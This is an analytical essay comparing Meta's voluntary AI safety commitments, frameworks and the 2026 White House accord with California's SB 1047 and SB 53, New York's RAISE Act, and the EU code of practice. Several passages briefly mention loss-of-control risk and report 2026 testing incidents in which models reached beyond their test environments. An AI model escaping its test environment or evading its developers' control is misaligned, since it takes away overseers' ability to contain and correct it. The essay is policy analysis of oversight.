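By the time Sherman wrote to Senator Wiener in June 2024, Meta had twice joined other companies in promising to test its most powerful models for dangerous abilities. It has since published two safety frameworks, refused to sign a European code on similar subjects, and joined a White House accord that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted. Critics ask how Meta can sincerely make such promises while fighting bills that would hold it to them. The answer depends on what Meta promised, which was much less than SB 1047 would have required but fairly close to what SB 53 requires.

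### Pledges in Washington and Seoul

Meta and six other companies made their first joint promises at the White House on July 21, 2023, according to COSSA's *White House Secures Commitments from Leading AI Companies for Safer AI Development*. They agreed to "red-team" their models, which means having testers try to draw out dangerous behavior, and to share information about the risks they found. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* lists biological threats, cyberattacks and self-replication among the abilities to test for. In the White House text, the companies also committed to report publicly on what each significant new model could and could not do.

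The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted that the pledges were non-binding and applied only to future models more capable than those then available, so they did not cover Llama 2, which Meta had released three days earlier. The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Meta had thus signed voluntary commitments meant to precede regulation, although the text did not specify which government would regulate or how strictly.

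In May 2024, five weeks before Sherman's letter, Meta and 15 other companies made a second set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish how it measured the risks of its frontier models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, who said the companies had also agreed not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated."

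That promise resembles the release ban in SB 1047, since both would keep a model off the market if its developer could not make it safe enough. But under the Seoul text, each company set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and no one could sue a company for setting the threshold too high or ignoring it. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general argue in court that the risk was unreasonable.

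### Meta's safety frameworks

The Seoul companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the February 2025 summit in Paris. Meta (2025) released its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, a week before the summit opened.

The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta began with a catastrophic outcome, such as an unskilled attacker releasing a known biological agent. It then worked out what the attacker would need to do and assessed whether a model could supply the missing skills. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" such an attack and the company could not reduce the risk. It would not release a model that would help significantly but not enough to carry out the attack. It could release lower-risk models, including with open weights.

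"Uniquely enable" is a narrower test than the one in SB 1047, which was whether a model would "materially enable" critical harm. If two companies' models gave the same substantial help to someone building a weapon, neither would be unique, so Meta could reasonably conclude that its own model had not reached the top level of risk. The help would still have been material under SB 1047. Meta can defend its test on the grounds that withholding a model prevents little if attackers can use another one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could release a dangerous model because the others already had.

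Meta replaced this framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on April 8, 2026, the day it announced Muse Spark. Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework adds a third area, loss of control, in which an AI system escapes effective human direction.

SB 53 had been in force for three months by then, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. The new framework therefore covers more of the risks the law addresses. The law may have prompted the change, although other developers had already written about loss of control and Meta's own models had become more capable. The law also names radiological and nuclear weapons, which are outside the three areas Meta says its framework currently focuses on.

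### The European code

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but it describes one way for companies to meet duties the EU's AI Act already imposes on them. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, and training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the EU amount.

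Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on July 18 that the company would not sign the code. He wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that it would hold back European companies wanting to build on frontier models, and Sherman had given a similar warning about startups in California.

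Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing the code. It has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way, and may face more questions from regulators as a result. Kaplan could therefore reject the code and still intend to obey the law.

His refusal is harder to reconcile with Meta's Seoul commitments. The code's safety chapter asks developers to write a framework, set levels of unacceptable risk, test their models against them and report serious incidents. Meta had promised most of this in 2024, apart from the incident reports. If it objected mainly to the copyright rules, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as Elon Musk's xAI did later that month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. So did Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, so open release evidently did not prevent a company from signing.

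However, the code is much more detailed than the Seoul text, and European regulators would have used it to judge signatories. A company might accept the general duties but consider particular measures unworkable. Kaplan did not identify any such measures in his short statement, so outsiders cannot easily assess that explanation.

### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

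Zuckerberg seems to have been the accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before, and *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg discussed it there with House Speaker Mike Johnson and later circulated a draft. The accounts rely on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But Politico confirmed the story with five people who knew about the meeting, so it is fairly well supported.

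*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

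SB 1047 had included outside audits, and legislators removed them from SB 53 in 2025 in response to opponents. A year later, Zuckerberg was promoting a pledge that included them. The timing fits two explanations. Meta may have changed its mind after several companies, including Meta, disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, or it may have been willing to accept audits all along, as long as no state could punish it over the results.

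The accord's audits are also weaker than those in SB 1047. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to publish redacted audit reports and let the attorney general see the full ones. Because Zuckerberg controls Meta, such a committee there would find it hard to overrule him. Stan notes that the accord has no penalties or timeline. Trump called it morally binding.

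Critics focused on the lack of enforcement. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg calls the accord "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which leaves Meta free to support such a law later but does not commit it to do so.

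### Promises and legal duties compared

The table compares Meta's promises with the duties in the final text of SB 1047, in SB 53 and in the amended RAISE Act. The last column lists only objections Meta made publicly under its own name. Meta also lobbied on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it has not disclosed which provisions it wanted to change.

| Duty | Meta's voluntary promise | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Meta's public objection |
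|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test for severe risks** | Yes, since 2023 | Required before release | Must describe its methods and follow them | As in SB 53 | SB 1047 relied on standards that did not exist |
| **Publish a safety framework** | Yes, since 2024 | Required, with redactions | Required | Required | None known |
| **Withhold models that are too dangerous** | Yes, by its own thresholds | Required, by a legal standard | Only if its framework says so | As in SB 53 | SB 1047 would deter open release |
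| **Report incidents** | General promise to share risk information | To the state within 72 hours | To the state, usually within 15 days | To the state within 72 hours | None known |
| **Protect whistleblowers** | Not in the joint pledges | Required | Required | Not included | None known |
| **Hire outside auditors** | Yes, since September 2026 | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required | None known |
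| **Accept penalties** | No | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training computation cost | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | SB 1047 could punish developers for others' misuse |

Meta's promises match the state laws most closely on testing and publishing a framework. They match least on protecting employees from being fired for reporting dangers, requiring incidents to be reported to officials by a deadline, and letting an attorney general seek a fine, all of which would give others power over the company.

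### What Meta has published and disclosed

In April 2026 Meta announced its new framework and a "Safety & Preparedness Report" for Muse Spark, the two main kinds of document that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. The law may not have required the report, because the first Muse Spark may have used less than 10^26 FLOP in its original training, as Muse Spark Open, a later release from the same family, probably did. If so, Meta deserves some credit for publishing more than it had to.

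Meta had disclosed less a year earlier, when it released Llama 4 two months after publishing its first framework. Meta concluded in the documentation that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. It described tests for chemical and biological weapons but gave no detailed results, so readers had to trust its judgment. In 2023 Meta had promised public reports on its models, but it specified little about how detailed they had to be.

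Meta also disclosed a testing incident in 2026 in which, according to Mascellino, a model reached beyond its test environment. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, covering mainly deaths, injuries and signs of greatly increased catastrophic risk. An escape that hurt no one might not qualify, so Meta's public disclosure may have gone further than the law required. Companies' reports to the state are confidential. California will begin publishing anonymized summaries in 2027, but these will not show how well any one company has complied.

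*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 a year after its passage, argues that the way California implements the law will matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad. If the attorney general never checks whether companies follow their frameworks, the legal duty to do so adds little to a voluntary promise.

### Independent grades

Two nonprofits have graded Meta often enough to allow a comparison. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. The institute's staff collect evidence on several dozen indicators from company documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts assigns grades. Meta received an F in December 2024, the lowest grade of six companies. It received a D in both July and December 2025. Its December 2025 score was 1.10 on a scale where a C is worth 2. Anthropic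 had the best score in both 2025 editions, a C+ each time.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looks more narrowly at risk management. It scores how well companies identify risks, set limits on them, reduce them and assign responsibility for them internally, using criteria from industries where accidents can be deadly. In July 2025 it gave Meta 22 percent, compared with 35 for Anthropic, 33 for OpenAI, 20 for Google DeepMind and 18 for xAI.

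Meta came third of five in SaferAI's ratings, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but was well behind it in the Index. This may be because SaferAI gives a lot of weight to what a framework says, while the Index also covers testing, governance and openness with the public. Meta had written a framework comparable to its rivals' but had published less evidence of using it. The July 2025 edition of the Index found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale harm such as bioterrorism.

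These grades depend on the judgment of people who mostly want companies to do more. Sneha Revanur, one of the Index's reviewers, founded Encode, which cosponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice. Every company scored low, which also suggests that the standards are demanding. Comparisons between companies are more informative than the absolute grades, since every company faced the same criteria. The 2025 grades came before Meta's new framework, so they can't be used to judge whether it is better.

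### The chatbot rules on minors

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. One passage permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, and said that the permitted answers were not necessarily the preferred ones. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

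Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesperson, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the number of senior people who approved the rules, unless none of them read the passages closely, which would also be a serious failure.

The rules concerned the safety of children using an ordinary consumer product. Testing models for biological weapons or cyberattack risks requires different experts and methods, so the rules do not show that Meta did that testing poorly. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have prohibited the rules either, because those bills concern mass casualties and very large financial losses. California addressed chatbots in a separate law, SB 243, which Newsom signed that October. It requires operators of companion chatbots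 to take steps to protect minors.

Meta had also promised to protect children, which the 2023 White House text listed among the companies' general aims. The chatbot rules are strong evidence that Meta fell short of that aim. They are weaker evidence about its commitments on catastrophic risk, but they bear on the common assumption that a company's internal review will catch serious mistakes without outside pressure. Several departments reviewed the rules, and Meta corrected them only after a reporter obtained a copy.

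The episode also shows why whistleblower protections matter to supporters of the state bills. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law, though, so it probably would not have covered an employee who leaked the chatbot rules.

### Whether the promises and the lobbying conflict

The charge of inconsistency combines four claims: Meta promised certain practices, the bills would have required them, Meta opposed the bills, and nobody who sincerely meant to follow a practice would oppose a law requiring it.

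Meta promised to test for severe risks, publish a framework and withhold models that were too dangerous. It did not promise to pay penalties, report incidents to a state by a deadline or protect whistleblowers, so opposing those duties would not break a promise. Its promise on outside audits came two years after SB 1047 and a year after SB 53, so Meta could have changed its position in that time.

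The promises also overlap with some bills more than others. SB 1047 went well beyond anything Meta had accepted, so Meta could keep every Seoul promise and still object to the bill's release ban. But Meta had recently promised to set thresholds and test against them, which weakens Sherman's complaint about missing standards. If Meta could decide for itself when a risk was intolerable, it could also have explained that decision to the state. However, SB 1047 would have both required an explanation and exposed Meta to penalties for getting the decision wrong, which is a greater risk than having to explain it.

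SB 53 is a better test of whether Meta's lobbying was consistent with its safety commitments, because the bill mostly requires disclosure. Meta lobbied on it without publicly opposing it. If Meta wanted only to remove the audits or lower the penalties, it was resisting terms it had never promised to accept. If it wanted to defeat the whole bill, it would have needed a reason beyond the burden of keeping its existing commitments.

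Cost is not a convincing reason for Meta to oppose the bills. Its revenue in 2025 was about $380,000 a minute, so in less than three minutes it took in enough to pay the maximum penalty for one violation. If Meta intended to keep its safety commitments, it would have had to pay for most of the required testing and writing anyway.

A better reason is flexibility. Methods for testing AI models change quickly, and Meta rewrote its own framework after 14 months. A statute that fixed the methods in 2025 might have required outdated tests by 2027. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by letting each company choose and revise its methods.

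Meta could also argue that legal enforcement makes companies less candid. Once a state can penalize a developer for departing from its framework, lawyers have a reason to remove ambitious promises and leave vague ones. This is probably the best argument against even a mild disclosure law, and it does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Supporters can reply that SB 53 prescribes the subjects a framework must cover and protects reasonable statements made in good faith, and they can question how much candor is worth without enforcement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept those commitments, and the average was 53 percent. The public had no way to know whether some companies had done more than they disclosed.

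Meta also says it is concerned about state laws differing from one another. A company can want one national rule for that reason and still intend to do everything the rule would require. This defense works only if Meta supports a national rule. When Meta requested federal preemption in March 2025, a month after publishing its first framework, it did not mention safety. Overriding state laws without replacing them would have left the public relying on Meta's voluntary promises. The charge of inconsistency is strongest here because it concerns Meta's opposition to enforceable state rules in general, not its objections to a badly drafted clause.

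A company that sincerely tests its models also has a commercial reason to want a law, because testing costs money and can delay a release, which gives an advantage to rivals that skip it. A law that applies to every large developer removes that advantage, which helps explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Meta may have thought that its competitors would find the new duties easier to meet, or that a mild law would lead to stricter ones. Both are understandable reasons for a company to lobby, but neither shows that the public is better off without the law.

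The accord has made it harder for Meta to defend voluntary action as a substitute for law, because the document Zuckerberg reportedly drafted says its measures might one day belong in legislation. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that until Congress acts, states have an opportunity and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens. Meta can answer that Congress should act instead, through a bill such as the FRONTIER Act.
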